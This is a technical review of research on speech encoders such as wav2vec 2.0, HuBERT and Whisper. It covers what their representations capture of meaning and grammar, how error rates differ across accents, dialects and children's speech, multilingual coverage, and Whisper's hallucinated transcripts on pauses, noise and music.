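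Whole sentences give the models more context. *What Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Know About Words?* used 638 pairs of spoken sentences that people had rated for similarity of meaning. Counting the words shared by the two transcripts gave a correlation of 0.4 with the ratings. The best layers of the speech models did at least 50% better, so their vectors contain more than a list of the words. A model trained on text reached 0.77. A version of HuBERT trained further on images and spoken descriptions of them reached 0.64, the highest of any speech model in the study. Pairing speech with images, and not only with text, can therefore improve the representation of meaning.

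The 2024 study by Choi and colleagues also gives reason to doubt that intent classification, the task of sorting spoken commands by purpose, tests for meaning. They replaced the speech model with a count of how often each word appears in the correct transcript, which gave the classifier no information about what any word means. It scored 100% on the original version of the dataset that SUPERB uses and matched or beat the speech models in nearly every other test. Whisper's advantage on such tasks when labels are scarce therefore suggests that words are easier to extract from its representations, but it is little evidence that they capture meaning better.

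### Grammar in 116,300 pairs of sentences

The most detailed test of grammar is *Layer-wise Minimal Pair Probing Reveals Contextual Grammatical-Conceptual Hierarchy in Speech Representations* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025). It uses 116,300 pairs of English sentences from two collections made for testing text models. Each pair contains an acceptable sentence and an unacceptable one that differ in a single word or word ending. A speech synthesiser read all the sentences in the same voice.

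The researchers ran the recordings through 16 frozen encoders and averaged each layer's vectors over the whole sentence. For each type of contrast, they trained a linear classifier to label sentences as acceptable or unacceptable, so random guessing would be right half the time. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM at their best layers.

| Type of contrast | Example | Accuracy |
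|---|---|---|
| Syntax | Mark figured out *that* (not *who*) most governments appreciate Steve. | over 90% |
| Syntax combined with meaning | Even Suzanne has *really* (not *ever*) joked around. | over 90% |
| Word forms | The *hospital* (not *hospitals*) appreciates Claire. | 80–90% |
| Concepts | A *kettle* (not a *hammer*) is used for boiling. | about 60% |

He and colleagues report that the self-supervised models matched or outperformed encoders trained for speech recognition on every type of contrast. They conclude that a model can learn rich grammar from audio alone. All the encoders captured grammar much better than concepts. Syntax could be decoded from the lower-middle layers, but word forms only from layers near the top.

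How far this applies to Whisper is unclear. He and colleagues list Whisper Base and Large among the speech recognisers when describing the models, but in parts of the analysis they group Whisper with Qwen-Audio, a language model that accepts audio. They say that encoders of that kind did better than the speech recognisers on syntax and word forms, but they give Whisper's scores only in charts. The encoder of Qwen2-Audio, a later version in the same test, started out as a Whisper encoder.

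The other speech recognisers listed are two S2T models, trained on LibriSpeech and its transcripts. They allow a fairer comparison in one respect, because wav2vec 2.0 Base and HuBERT Base were trained on the same 960 hours of audio. With those recordings, an encoder trained to predict transcripts apparently encoded grammar no better than one trained to predict hidden audio. S2T also did badly at transcribing unfamiliar speech, so it is a poor example of what training on text can achieve.

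The last layers again behave differently. In the self-supervised models, accuracy fell sharply in the final few layers, whereas in the text-trained encoders it held steady or rose, according to the main text. An appendix reports a late drop for encoders fine-tuned for speech recognition and a continued rise for Whisper and the Qwen models. The two statements use different measures. The main text gives plain accuracy, while the appendix adjusts it for the accuracy of the same network with random weights:

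$$\text{selection score} = A_{\text{trained}} \left(1 + \frac{0.5 - A_{\text{untrained}}}{0.5}\right)$$

If the trained network scored 0.90 and the untrained one 0.60, the result would be 0.72. A drop in the upper layers could therefore mean that the untrained network did better there. Whisper is the safer example of an encoder that keeps grammatical information to the end, since both accounts report that it does.

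HuBERT's last layer is among the best for relations between speech sounds but much worse for grammar than its middle layers. This fits its training, since the last layer is trained to predict clusters that resemble speech sounds. Whisper's last layer, by contrast, feeds a decoder that generates sentences. The training signal clearly affects where an encoder encodes linguistic information, but its effect on how much the encoder learns is harder to establish.

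The timing of the information also differs. When the classifier was given a single frame instead of the sentence average, accuracy for the self-supervised and S2T models was highest about half a second before the word that made the difference. For Whisper and Qwen-Audio, it rose gradually and peaked around the start of that word or just after it. These encoders process the whole sentence at once, so a frame can contain information about what follows, and the early peak is therefore not evidence that the models predicted the mistake.

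### Grammar or telltale words?

A classifier can sometimes pass these tests without using grammar. In the pair about Suzanne, the unacceptable sentence contains "ever" and the acceptable one contains "really". If most pairs of that type do the same, the classifier only has to detect "ever", and an average over all the frames may be enough for that. Untrained networks with random weights also scored above chance on syntax in many cases, which He and colleagues attribute to acoustic cues that correlate with sentence structure. Accuracy fell to chance when they replaced the vectors with random numbers, which rules out a fault in the procedure but not help from individual words.

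The same problem could exaggerate the gap between grammar and concepts by lowering the scores on concepts. The words "hammer" and "kettle" can each appear in both true and false sentences, so detecting either one doesn't help a classifier much. The classifier has to relate the object to its use, which an average of the frames may not allow.

Subject-verb agreement is better evidence of grammar. If the sentences include singular and plural subjects with both forms of the verb, the classifier can't rely on either word alone and needs some information about how they fit together. The self-supervised models' 80% to 90% on word forms is therefore more convincing than their higher score on syntax. A stricter test would give the same classifier a count of the words in each sentence, as Choi and colleagues did for spoken commands, and credit the speech models only with accuracy above that baseline.

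The recordings may also favour some models, because a clear synthetic voice reading complete sentences is more like an audiobook than like most speech on the web. Results could differ for noisy or spontaneous speech and for other languages, as He and colleagues note. Averaging may also be a problem for Whisper, which normally pads every recording to 30 seconds with silence. A three-second sentence fills only 150 of its 1,500 frames, so unless the experimenter removes the rest, nine tenths of the averaged frames are silence. The paper does not mention removing these frames.

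### Do Whisper and HuBERT learn the same features?

Probes and CCA can find only the properties that a researcher thinks to label. To look for patterns without labels, researchers can use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds an encoder's vector for each frame as the sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Ideally each item, called a feature, corresponds to one recognisable thing, such as laughter or a particular vowel.

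Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026), in *AudioSAE*, trained sparse autoencoders on every encoder layer of HuBERT Base and Whisper Small, using about 2,800 hours of speech, music and environmental sounds. The two encoders have the same number of layers and vectors of the same length. Each dictionary had 6,144 features, of which about 50 were active in a typical frame. To compare dictionaries, the researchers counted two features as equivalent if they were active in largely the same places. With $A$ and $B$ as the sets of places where each feature is active, the measure is

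$$\chi = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

and $\chi$ had to exceed a fixed threshold.

The features that autoencoders found in HuBERT did not match those found in Whisper. This would mean little if two autoencoders trained on the same model also disagreed, so Aparin and colleagues repeated the training from different random starting points. In HuBERT's last layer, 3,164 features, about half, had an equivalent in the second autoencoder. In its first layer only 419 did, so comparisons between the models are much less informative there. The difference between HuBERT and Whisper seems real, at least in the upper layers.

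Aparin and colleagues suggest that both the training data and the objectives are responsible for this difference, so we can't attribute it to text alone. This version of HuBERT was trained only on English audiobooks, while Whisper was trained on many languages and kinds of recording. Two encoders may also encode the same information in different features. For example, they could represent the same word with features that become active at different points within it, and this measure would count those features as unrelated.

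### How easily each encoder's vectors become text

Training a speech encoder on transcripts doesn't necessarily make it easy to get text out of its vectors. Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Disentanglement of Textual and Acoustic Features in Pre-trained Speech Encoders*, tested this for several encoders. They froze each one and trained a linear layer with CTC to turn a weighted sum of its layers into letters, using 17.4 hours of transcribed speech. On LibriSpeech, the word error rate was 45% for HuBERT Base, 35% for HuBERT Large and 49% for Whisper Small's encoder. Whisper Small's encoder, which was trained on transcripts, was thus slightly harder to get text out of than HuBERT Base, which has the same dimensions but was trained without them.

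The study's main aim was to separate the content of speech from its sound. A small network compresses each frame's vector to 128 numbers, with a penalty for every bit of information it keeps. In the first stage, it is trained to produce the transcript, so it keeps what helps with the text and discards the rest. A second network then receives the original vector and learns what else helps to recognise emotion or the speaker. Because the text is already available, the penalty discourages this network from storing the words a second time.

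The next table shows probe results for Common Voice recordings from 24 speakers. Random guessing would identify the speaker 4% of the time. "Fine-tuned" models had extra training on transcripts.

| Encoder | WER, original vectors (%) | WER, text part (%) | Speaker accuracy, original vectors (%) | Speaker accuracy, text part (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 Base | 61 | 48 | 100 | 7 |
| HuBERT Base | 57 | 44 | 98 | 7 |
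| HuBERT Large | 46 | 32 | 92 | 6 |
| Whisper Small | 60 | 42 | 92 | 6 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Base, fine-tuned | 17 | 20 | 100 | 6 |
| HuBERT Large, fine-tuned | 14 | 17 | 90 | 5 |

After the separation, the text part revealed almost nothing about the speaker, and the part that the second network kept was useless for transcription, with a WER of about 100%. The vectors of all these models therefore mix voice and content, but a small network can separate them. The method also helps to explain what emotion scores depend on. In HuBERT, the sound of the voice contributed most to recognising emotion in the middle layers, and the words contributed most in the last layer.

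Whisper does slightly worse than HuBERT Base with a linear layer on the original vectors, and slightly better with the small network, which can combine the numbers in more complex ways. The gap is at most three points in either case. The test recordings come from neither LibriSpeech nor any other audiobook collection. Training on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio did not give Whisper's encoder a clear lead over HuBERT Base, which learned from 960 hours of audio without transcripts.

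Training on text can have a large effect. Fine-tuning cut the WER of wav2vec 2.0 Base from 61% to 17%, and most of the improvement came in the last layers, which were useless for transcription before fine-tuning. In the fine-tuned models, a single output layer predicts letters directly from the encoder's vectors, so training pushes the encoder to represent letters in those vectors. Whisper's training does not push its encoder to do this, because the decoder can combine information from many frames to produce the spelling.

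A study of French words that sound the same but are spelled differently, reported by Gessinger and colleagues, points to the same division of labour. The information needed to choose the right word was mainly in the middle encoder layers of wav2vec 2.0, while in Whisper it was mainly in the decoder and in the connections through which the decoder reads the encoder's output.

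## Accent, dialect and language: whose speech each model represents well

The tests of grammar and meaning mostly used clear English in standard accents. A model can pass them and still serve other speakers badly. "Bias" in a speech model can refer to three different things:

- **Unequal error rates:** the system makes more mistakes for one group of speakers than for another.
- **Group separation:** a probe can tell from the encoder's vectors which group a speaker belongs to.
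- **Social associations:** one group's voices lie closer than another's to speech that listeners find pleasant.

A model's representations can distinguish groups of speakers even when the model transcribes those groups equally well. A probe on Whisper large-v3 identified speakers' gender with 94.6% accuracy, yet *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) reports that the model had the same word error rate, 11.1%, for men and women on Common Voice. It would be hard to prevent a model from separating groups. Lin, Tsai and colleagues point out in *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) that accent and voice share the same sound wave as the words, which makes them harder to remove than a revealing word in a text.

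### Who is in the training audio

Little is known about the volunteers who read for LibriVox. Slaughter, Greenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-trained Speech Processing Models Contain Human-Like Biases*, cite an analysis of contributors whose names suggest a gender, which classed 45.3% as female and 54.7% as male. These are shares of people, not of hours of audio. Slaughter and colleagues found no accent figures for LibriVox, so as a rough guide they give those for Common Voice, where 47% of the English speech with an accent label is American and 16% is from England.

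LibriSpeech has few examples of the grammar of African American English, a rule-governed variety that many Black Americans speak. In *Self-supervised Speech Representations Still Struggle with African American Vernacular English*, Chang, Chou and colleagues (2024) cite a count showing that three common features of this grammar, including "ain't" and the "be" in "she be working", are rare in the dataset. WavLM Large's training audio may include more of this variety, because it contains podcasts and YouTube videos.

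Whisper's training data is unpublished, so outsiders can't count the speakers in it. Captioned web audio presumably favours people whose speech somebody thought worth captioning, and filtering may narrow the range of speakers further. In their public reconstruction of Whisper's data, Ngo and colleagues dropped recordings whose captions differed too much from an automatic transcript. If the recogniser makes more mistakes on a dialect, this filter will discard a larger share of that dialect's accurate captions. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) cites a similar finding for written text, where common quality filters remove documents in African American English more often than documents in mainstream American English.

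### Error rates on African American English

Chang and colleagues tested whether self-supervised pretraining closes the gap between the two varieties. They froze four encoders, including the multilingual XLS-R, and trained a small recogniser on each with 100 hours of LibriSpeech. They tested the recognisers on interviews from CORAAL, the collection of African American speech, and on recordings of young white speakers of mainstream American English. They matched 922 recordings from each collection by age, gender and length. The last row of the table is for a recogniser that takes a plain spectrogram as input.

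| Input | WER, African American English (%) | WER, mainstream (%) | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 52.8 | 37.2 | 15.6 | 1.42 |
| HuBERT Large | 43.7 | 29.8 | 13.9 | 1.47 |
| WavLM Large | 28.1 | 21.3 | 6.8 | 1.32 |
| XLS-R | 52.7 | 39.0 | 13.7 | 1.35 |
| Spectrogram | 74.8 | 65.3 | 9.5 | 1.15 |

Pretraining helped both groups, but it removed 51% of the errors on mainstream speech and only 41% of those on African American English. The ratio of the African American English error rate to the mainstream rate therefore rose with every encoder. The difference in percentage points rose with three encoders and fell with WavLM, so WavLM made the system fairer only by the second measure.

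Some of the gap comes from recording quality. The mainstream speakers sat in a sound-insulated booth, and their audio scored 3.00 out of 5 on an automatic quality rating, against 2.29 for the interviews. Comparing utterances within the interviews avoids this problem, and there WER rose with the share of words that had features of African American English, with correlations of 0.44 to 0.61 for the four encoders.

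The kind of audio seems to matter more than the amount. XLS-R was trained on about 450 times as many hours as wav2vec 2.0 and did no better on African American English. About 85% of its audio came from the European Parliament. WavLM, with about a fifth as much audio as XLS-R but a wider range of English, made roughly half as many errors, although its training objective also differs.

### A consonant that nobody pronounced

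Speakers of African American English often drop the last consonant of a cluster at the end of a word, so "test" sounds like "tes'". Speakers of other varieties do this too, at different rates. Linguists call this consonant cluster reduction, and earlier studies had linked it to recognition errors. In *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction*, Mojarad and Tang (2026) investigated whether these errors originate in the encoder.

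One study used 6,760 examples of word-final consonant clusters from CORAAL, spoken by people from Washington and Detroit. Speakers pronounced both consonants in 3,409 of them and dropped the last one in 3,351. Wav2vec 2.0 Base and Whisper Small, whose encoders have the same number of layers and the same vector length, processed each utterance, and the vectors were averaged over the cluster. The probe, a small network with one hidden layer, was always tested on speakers it had not been trained on.

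In one experiment, the probe predicted whether the speaker had dropped the consonant. Its accuracy was about 70% to 80% with both encoders, compared with 50% for guessing. In the other, Mojarad and Tang used only words ending in "nt" or "nd". They trained the probe to distinguish the two endings using the "n" in words whose "t" or "d" the speaker had dropped, then tested it on the same task with fully pronounced words. Accuracy at the best layer was 93% to 95% with wav2vec 2.0 and 94% to 96% with Whisper. When they shuffled the labels, it fell to between 46% and 53%.

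The probe identified which consonant was missing more reliably than it detected that one was missing. Mojarad and Tang attribute this to reduction being a matter of degree and to the encoders placing reduced and full pronunciations close together. An alignment program assigned the labels by choosing whichever of two pronunciations fitted the audio better, so labelling errors could also have lowered the detection score.

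A simpler explanation for the high scores on the missing consonant may be that the probe recognised words. The training and test speakers were different, but the words could be the same. A probe that has learned to recognise "want" can infer the "t" without any trace of it in the sound. Mojarad and Tang used at most 100 examples of any word in this experiment, which stops one word from dominating but still leaves plenty for the probe to learn it. Accuracy peaked around layer 9 in both models, close to the layer where wav2vec 2.0 Base is best at matching words. However, information about individual sounds is also strong in the middle layers, so the location of the peak doesn't show which information the probe used. The sound may also contain a real trace of the "t", because English speakers shorten the vowel before "nt". Testing the probe on words absent from its training set, or on pairs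 such as "sent" and "send", would help to separate these explanations.

The distinction matters less for transcription, because either kind of information would help a recogniser write the word. Both encoders evidently keep enough information to identify these words, so at least part of the higher error rate must come from how the rest of the system turns vectors into text. The probe was trained on speech from African American speakers, whereas a recogniser trained on LibriSpeech learns mostly from people who pronounce these clusters differently. The errors that Chang and colleagues counted fit this account. Their systems wrote "is" for "it's" 461 times and "an" for "and" 207 times, spelling the words as the speakers had pronounced them.

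### Grammar, and bigger models

Dropped consonants explain little of the overall error rate. Mojarad and Tang compared cluster reduction, the dropping of a consonant from a cluster, with the null copula, the omission of "is" or "are" in sentences such as "She happy". They tested five released recognisers, two of them self-supervised, on 10,036 utterances from 223 speakers. The null copula raised an utterance's WER more than cluster reduction did. Cluster reduction mainly affected the word it occurred in, and its effect on the WER of the whole utterance was significant for only one of the self-supervised models. When the two occurred together, their effects added up but did not compound.

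WER also counts a system's changes to a speaker's grammar as errors, even if it recognised every spoken word. If someone says "she happy" and the system writes "she is happy", that is one error in two words, a WER of 50%. But grammar doesn't fully explain the gap in WER between Black and white speakers. In a 2020 test of commercial recognisers, cited by Mojarad and Tang, Koenecke and colleagues found that the gap was just as large on identical phrases.

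In Mojarad and Tang's study, larger or better-trained versions of the same model had a lower WER overall, but neither feature's effect was consistently smaller. They also cite Metzger and colleagues, who audited 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 and found that the gap between mainstream American English and minority accents was not reliably shrinking.

Whisper makes far fewer errors on African American English than a wav2vec 2.0 model fine-tuned on audiobooks (16.2% against 35.6%), but these figures don't show how much its accuracy varies between groups of speakers. In *ASR-FAIRBENCH* (2025), even the smallest Whisper model did better on overall fairness than fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT models. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* divides the word error rate of the worst-served group by that of the best-served group. From Whisper Small to large-v3, this ratio fell from 4.04 to 3.13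 for ethnicity but rose from 3.23 to 5.34 for accent. The ratio can rise even if every group's error rate falls, as long as the best-served group's falls proportionally most.

Broad training data does not guarantee good results for every group of speakers within a language. *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) compared Whisper with systems trained on Dutch adult speech. Whisper did worst on speakers outside the standard adult group, especially non-native speakers.

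### Which layers serve some speakers worse

Herron, Hjuler and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Become Unfair?*, looked for the point in the encoder where these gaps appear. They trained a linear layer to transcribe speech from each layer of several wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM models and of Whisper Medium's encoder. For a characteristic such as age, with $G$ groups, they measured bias as the average distance of a group's WER from the overall WER:

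$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{G} \sum_{g=1}^{G} \left| \mathrm{WER}_g - \mathrm{WER} \right|$$

Gaps in transcription accuracy by age, native language and dialect were largest in or near the layers that gave the best transcripts. Children and non-native speakers had the worst results. In speaker identification, by contrast, the early layers were both the most accurate and the most consistent across groups. Whisper's encoder showed much the same patterns as the other models.

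When a linear classifier can recover hardly any text from a layer, every group's WER is close to 100%, so the gaps between groups are small. Small gaps in these poor layers are therefore not a sign of fairness. A wav2vec 2.0 model trained only on French also served non-native speakers of English worse than native speakers, which an imbalance of accents in English training audio can't explain. Herron and colleagues suspect that some groups' speech in these collections is inherently harder to model.

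Fine-tuning the encoders on Common Voice transcripts lowered the WER but hardly changed the gaps between groups, even with a method meant to hide the speaker's identity from the upper layers. Herron and colleagues conclude that the bias is set during pretraining. Their main test set and the training data for its linear layers were both balanced across groups, which is evidence that the gap doesn't come only from a text layer trained without speech from those groups. But they didn't test cluster reduction, so the encoder could represent that feature adequately and still represent children's speech badly.

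*Speaker Group Encoding in Self-supervised Speech Recognition Models* tested how well many of the same kinds of encoder separate groups of speakers. Ordinary probes tended to memorise which individuals belonged to which group, so the study compressed each vector to five numbers and trained the probe to ignore the speaker's identity. The probes could detect gender, age, dialect and native-speaker status to varying degrees, but not social class. WavLM Large separated groups most clearly. Multilingual pretraining made little difference to wav2vec 2.0.

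After fine-tuning for transcription, gender and age became much harder to detect in the later layers, while dialect, ethnicity and native-speaker status remained about as easy to detect as before. The study suggests that the surviving information is useful for transcription. Dialect affects which sounds correspond to which letters, while a speaker's pitch has little to do with spelling. If so, removing all dialect information to make a model fairer could worsen recognition for the speakers it is meant to help.

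### Voices and pleasantness

Slaughter and colleagues adapted a test of social associations from research on text models. It measures whether one group's voices are more similar than another's to emotional speech that listeners had rated as pleasant. For the vector $w$ of a recording, with $A$ as the pleasant recordings and $B$ as the unpleasant ones, the association is

$$s(w) = \operatorname{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(w, a) - \operatorname{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(w, b)$$

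The effect size $d$ is the difference between the average associations of two groups, $X$ and $Y$, divided by the standard deviation over all their recordings:

$$d = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x \in X} s(x) - \operatorname{mean}_{y \in Y} s(y)}{\operatorname{std}_{w \in X \cup Y} s(w)}$$

Slaughter and colleagues tested 16 models from all four families. At least 14 placed female, young, American-accented, European American and non-disabled speakers closer to pleasant speech than the groups they were compared with. People tend to favour the same groups in tests of automatic associations. Only 6 of the 16 models placed human voices closer to pleasant speech than synthetic ones.

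Model family had no significant overall effect, so training on transcripts neither prevents these associations nor seems necessary for them. The associations partly carried over to emotion classifiers that Slaughter and colleagues trained on the encoders. These classifiers rated the same group as more positive in 66 of 96 comparisons, where chance would give 48.

The associations are harder to interpret. Six white actors aged 19 to 21 recorded all the pleasant and unpleasant speech, so a voice could be close to the pleasant recordings for purely acoustic reasons. The European American and African American recordings also came from different collections, which may have used different rooms and microphones. The tests of gender, age and accent are better controlled, since their speakers all read the same paragraph for the same archive.

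In *On the social bias of speech self-supervised models*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024) checked whether simple acoustic features already contain the associations. The table gives $d$ for several representations. A positive value means that the young, American or female voices were closer to pleasant speech than the old, Korean or male ones.

| Representation | Age | Nationality | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
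| Mel spectrogram | −0.32 | −0.07 | 0.03 |
| MFCCs | −0.05 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Base | 0.51 | 0.21 | 1.21 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| HuBERT Base | 0.52 | 0.68 | 1.04 |

The learned representations have stronger associations than the acoustic features, and these associations generally grew during pretraining. All these models trained only on LibriSpeech audio, without text. The effect size $d$ also depends heavily on the shape of the network. A wav2vec 2.0 model with three wide layers had a $d$ of 0.07 for gender, while one with twelve narrow layers and almost the same number of parameters had a $d$ of 0.85. Both learned from the same audiobooks, so $d$ does not directly measure prejudice in the training data.

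### Children

Children are among the speakers that models handle worst in Herron and colleagues' tests. The youngest children are even harder for models because their vocal tracts and control of speech are still developing. In *BabAR*, Lavechin, Bergelson and Levy (2026) fine-tuned six self-supervised models to label the speech sounds of 560 children, aged five months to eight years, in five languages.

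| Model | Pretraining audio | Phoneme error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 Base | 960 hours of English audiobooks | 57.5 |
| WavLM Base | 960 hours of English audiobooks | 55.6 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Base, home recordings | 4,300 hours from English-speaking families | 54.8 |
| XLSR, a multilingual wav2vec 2.0 Large | 53,000 hours of adult speech | 52.2 |
| BabyHuBERT | 13,000 hours from families, in several languages | 46.2 |

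The sixth model, HuBERT Base, did about as well as the other two audiobook models, so BabyHuBERT's lead does not come from its architecture. BabyHuBERT also beats XLSR, a larger model trained on four times as much audio. But training on child speech alone isn't enough, because the wav2vec 2.0 model trained on home recordings in English barely improved on the audiobook models. Lavechin and colleagues warn that the models differ in too many ways to credit any one factor. Including up to 20 seconds of surrounding audio lowered BabyHuBERT's error to 43.5%. Some of the remaining errors reflect disagreement about the correct transcription, as studies of human transcribers of child speech report agreement between 51% and 97%.

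The comparison does not include Whisper. Liu and colleagues tested Whisper's 74-million-parameter version on young children's speech and found a word error rate of about 51%, so training on captioned web audio hasn't solved the problem either.

### How much carries over between languages

An encoder trained on one language represents the sounds of another surprisingly well. In *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information*, Gubian, Krehan and colleagues (2025) probed four wav2vec 2.0 models, trained on one language each (English, French, Mandarin or Vietnamese), and tested every model on all four languages and Thai. Mandarin, Vietnamese and Thai are tone languages, in which pitch distinguishes words.

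Models did best on the speech sounds and tones of their own training language, but the advantage was usually small. It began at about the fourth to sixth of the 12 layers. In later layers, the probes for the training language kept improving while those for other languages levelled off or got worse. The models had no such advantage in identifying speakers. Even the models trained on English and French, which have no tones, represented tones to some extent.

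The advantage was largest for Vietnamese, whose model had 13,000 hours of training audio, including YouTube recordings, compared with 960 hours of audiobooks for English. The amount and variety of audio may therefore explain part of the apparent effect of language. The overall similarity helps explain why people can fine-tune a model on a language that was not in its training audio, although fine-tuning still has to supply the spelling and vocabulary.

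### Transcribed hours per language

Whisper has to learn the spelling of every language from its training transcripts, so its accuracy depends strongly on how many there are. Radford and colleagues tested it on FLEURS, a dataset with the same sentences in 102 languages, and plotted each language's WER against its hours of transcribed training audio. On logarithmic scales the points lay close to a straight line, with a squared correlation ($r^2$) of 0.83. WER halved for every 16-fold increase in hours, which corresponds to

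$$\mathrm{WER} \propto \text{hours}^{-1/4}$$

A language with a WER of 40% from 10 hours of transcribed audio would need 160 hours to reach 20% and 2,560 hours to reach 10%. Few languages have that much. Hebrew, Telugu, Chinese and Korean had higher error rates than this trend predicts. Radford and colleagues suggest that these languages share too little with the mostly Indo-European training data, that the tokeniser splits their scripts badly, or that their transcripts are of lower quality.

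The line compares different languages, so it may not predict how much more data would help any one of them. Another experiment by Radford and colleagues suggests that it overestimates the benefit of more data for large datasets. When they increased the whole training set of a medium-sized model from 54,486 to 681,070 hours, the average WER on languages other than English fell from 36.4% to 29.2%, whereas the line would predict about 19%. They suspect either that the models need longer training and more parameters to benefit from so much data, or that extra data has nearly stopped helping.

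Hours of training data predict quality much less well for translation into English, with an $r^2$ of only 0.24. Mislabelled audio is one reason. Welsh nominally had the fourth-largest amount of translation data, but most of it was English speech that the language detector had misclassified, and Whisper scored only 13 BLEU on Welsh.

### Multilingual models that learn without transcripts

Self-supervised training should suit languages with few transcripts because it can use untranscribed recordings, but these are also unevenly distributed across languages. The European Parliament recordings that make up most of XLS-R's training audio cover only 23 languages. The source with the most languages, a YouTube collection covering 107, supplies only 6,600 hours, an average of about 62 hours per language.

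Meta has since extended the wav2vec 2.0 method to more than 1,000 languages with MMS in 2023 and more than 1,600 with Omnilingual ASR in November 2025. Both still had to be trained on transcribed speech before they could transcribe. For MMS, Meta mainly used readings of the New Testament, averaging about 32 hours per language. MMS covers many languages that Whisper lacks, but its labelled speech has the same weakness as audiobooks, since it is mostly people reading one kind of text aloud.

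In favourable cases, a recogniser needs little labelled speech. Chang and colleagues cite one for Māori, built on self-supervised representations, that reached a WER of 23% with four hours of recordings. Māori spelling follows pronunciation closely, so the text layer has less to learn than it would for English. XLS-R, with its encoder frozen, did much worse across the languages in ML-SUPERB, even with an hour of labelled speech in each. Omnilingual ASR can also attempt a language it was never trained to transcribe if the user supplies a few recordings with transcripts as examples.

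## Errors inherited from transcripts: invented text, tidied speech and guessed names

Whisper learns from its transcripts both how to spell and to write things that nobody said. During development, Radford and colleagues noticed that it often added a plausible but almost always incorrect name for the speaker. Many of its training transcripts name the person speaking, so the model learned to predict a name even though 30 seconds of audio rarely reveal it. Brief fine-tuning on transcripts without speaker names stopped this.

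The same can happen with any text that appears in captions without support in the audio. The training loss is lowest when the decoder's probabilities match how often each token follows the earlier text in captions of similar audio. If the audio $x$ carries no information about the next token, the best prediction is

$$p(y_i \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1}, x) \approx p(y_i \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

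The decoder then continues the text the way captions usually continue. Suppose many uploaders caption the closing music of their videos "thanks for watching". The decoder may start to write this when it receives music, and once it has written "thanks for", "watching" is likely to follow whatever the audio contains. Researchers call fluent text that corresponds to nothing in the recording a hallucination.

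Whisper's training data is unpublished, so outsiders can't count such captions in it. Frieske and Shi (2024), in *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition*, ran a small-scale test of the effect of wrong transcripts. They trained an encoder-decoder Transformer on 360 hours of LibriSpeech, with about 8% of the examples pairing audio with the wrong text. The effects in the last column became clear when they raised this share to 16%.

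| Mismatched examples | Average WER at 8% | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.4 | |
| Different recordings, each with a different wrong transcript | 13.9 | more hallucinations when noise precedes the speech |
| Different recordings with the same few wrong transcripts | 27.4 | copies of those transcripts |
| The same few recordings with different wrong transcripts | 12.2 | little change |
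| Ten mismatched pairs, repeated many times | 15.4 | more repeated words |

Repeated captions such as "thanks for watching" resemble the third row. In the second row, most of the invented sentences were not copies of training text, and the WER barely reflected the problem. However, Frieske and Shi counted hallucinations with an automatic rule that, according to a later study, barely agreed with human judges. The copying is better established because they traced it to specific training transcripts.

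### Invented sentences around real speech

Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, sent OpenAI's Whisper service 13,140 short recordings from interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder. They transcribed every recording twice, in April and May 2023, because invented text tends to change from one run to the next. They then checked the cases where the two transcripts differed by several words and contained more than the speaker had said.

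In 187 recordings, or 1.4%, Whisper added text that nobody spoke. One speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter". The first transcript added a description of combining butter in a mixing bowl, and the second added one of dipping sticks in egg wash. Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of the transcripts with invented text harmful. Violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes appeared in 19%, made-up names, relationships or illnesses in 13%, and false signs of authority, such as website links or thanks to viewers, in 8%. The true rate is probably higher than 1.4%, because the method misses invented text that is identical in both transcripts.

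Hallucinations occurred in 1.7% of recordings from people with aphasia and 1.2% of those from other speakers. People with aphasia pause more, and 41% of their audio contained no voice, compared with 15% for the others. After Koenecke and colleagues adjusted for pauses and word count, the effect of aphasia was not statistically significant at the 5% level. Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, used longer recordings from the same archive and found a much larger difference. Of the 56 hallucinations they confirmed, 53 were in speech from people with aphasia. The effect remained strong after they adjusted for pauses and background noise, so pauses may be only part of the explanation. The problem matters in medicine, where a tool built on Whisper had transcribed over 7 million doctor visits, according to reporting cited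 by Mei and colleagues.

In December 2023, after an update from OpenAI, Whisper invented text for only 12 of the 187 recordings. Koenecke and colleagues found no invented text in five other companies' transcripts of the same recordings, and called hallucination a problem specific to OpenAI. But they had chosen these recordings because Whisper failed on them, so the comparison can't show how often the other services invent text on other recordings. Mei and colleagues, using transcripts from October 2023, also found hallucinations only in Whisper's output.

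This no longer holds for newer recognisers. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a paper about whispered speech rather than the Whisper model, tested several systems on recordings of noise. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each produced text for 25.2% of the files, and Funasr-ASR for 29.3%.

### Silence, music and noise

Audio without speech makes hallucinations easy to identify, because any words in the output are wrong. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 such recordings, excluding music. The model produced text for 40.3% of them. "Thank you" and "thanks for watching" made up 35% of these outputs, and others were subtitle credits, including one for a volunteer captioning community. These phrases strongly suggest that the text comes from video captions.

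The kind of sound had little influence on what text Whisper produced. When Barański and colleagues cut or joined the same sounds to make clips of different lengths, 52% of the one-second clips produced text, compared with 12% at ten seconds and 62% at thirty. The new text usually differed from what the original clip had produced.

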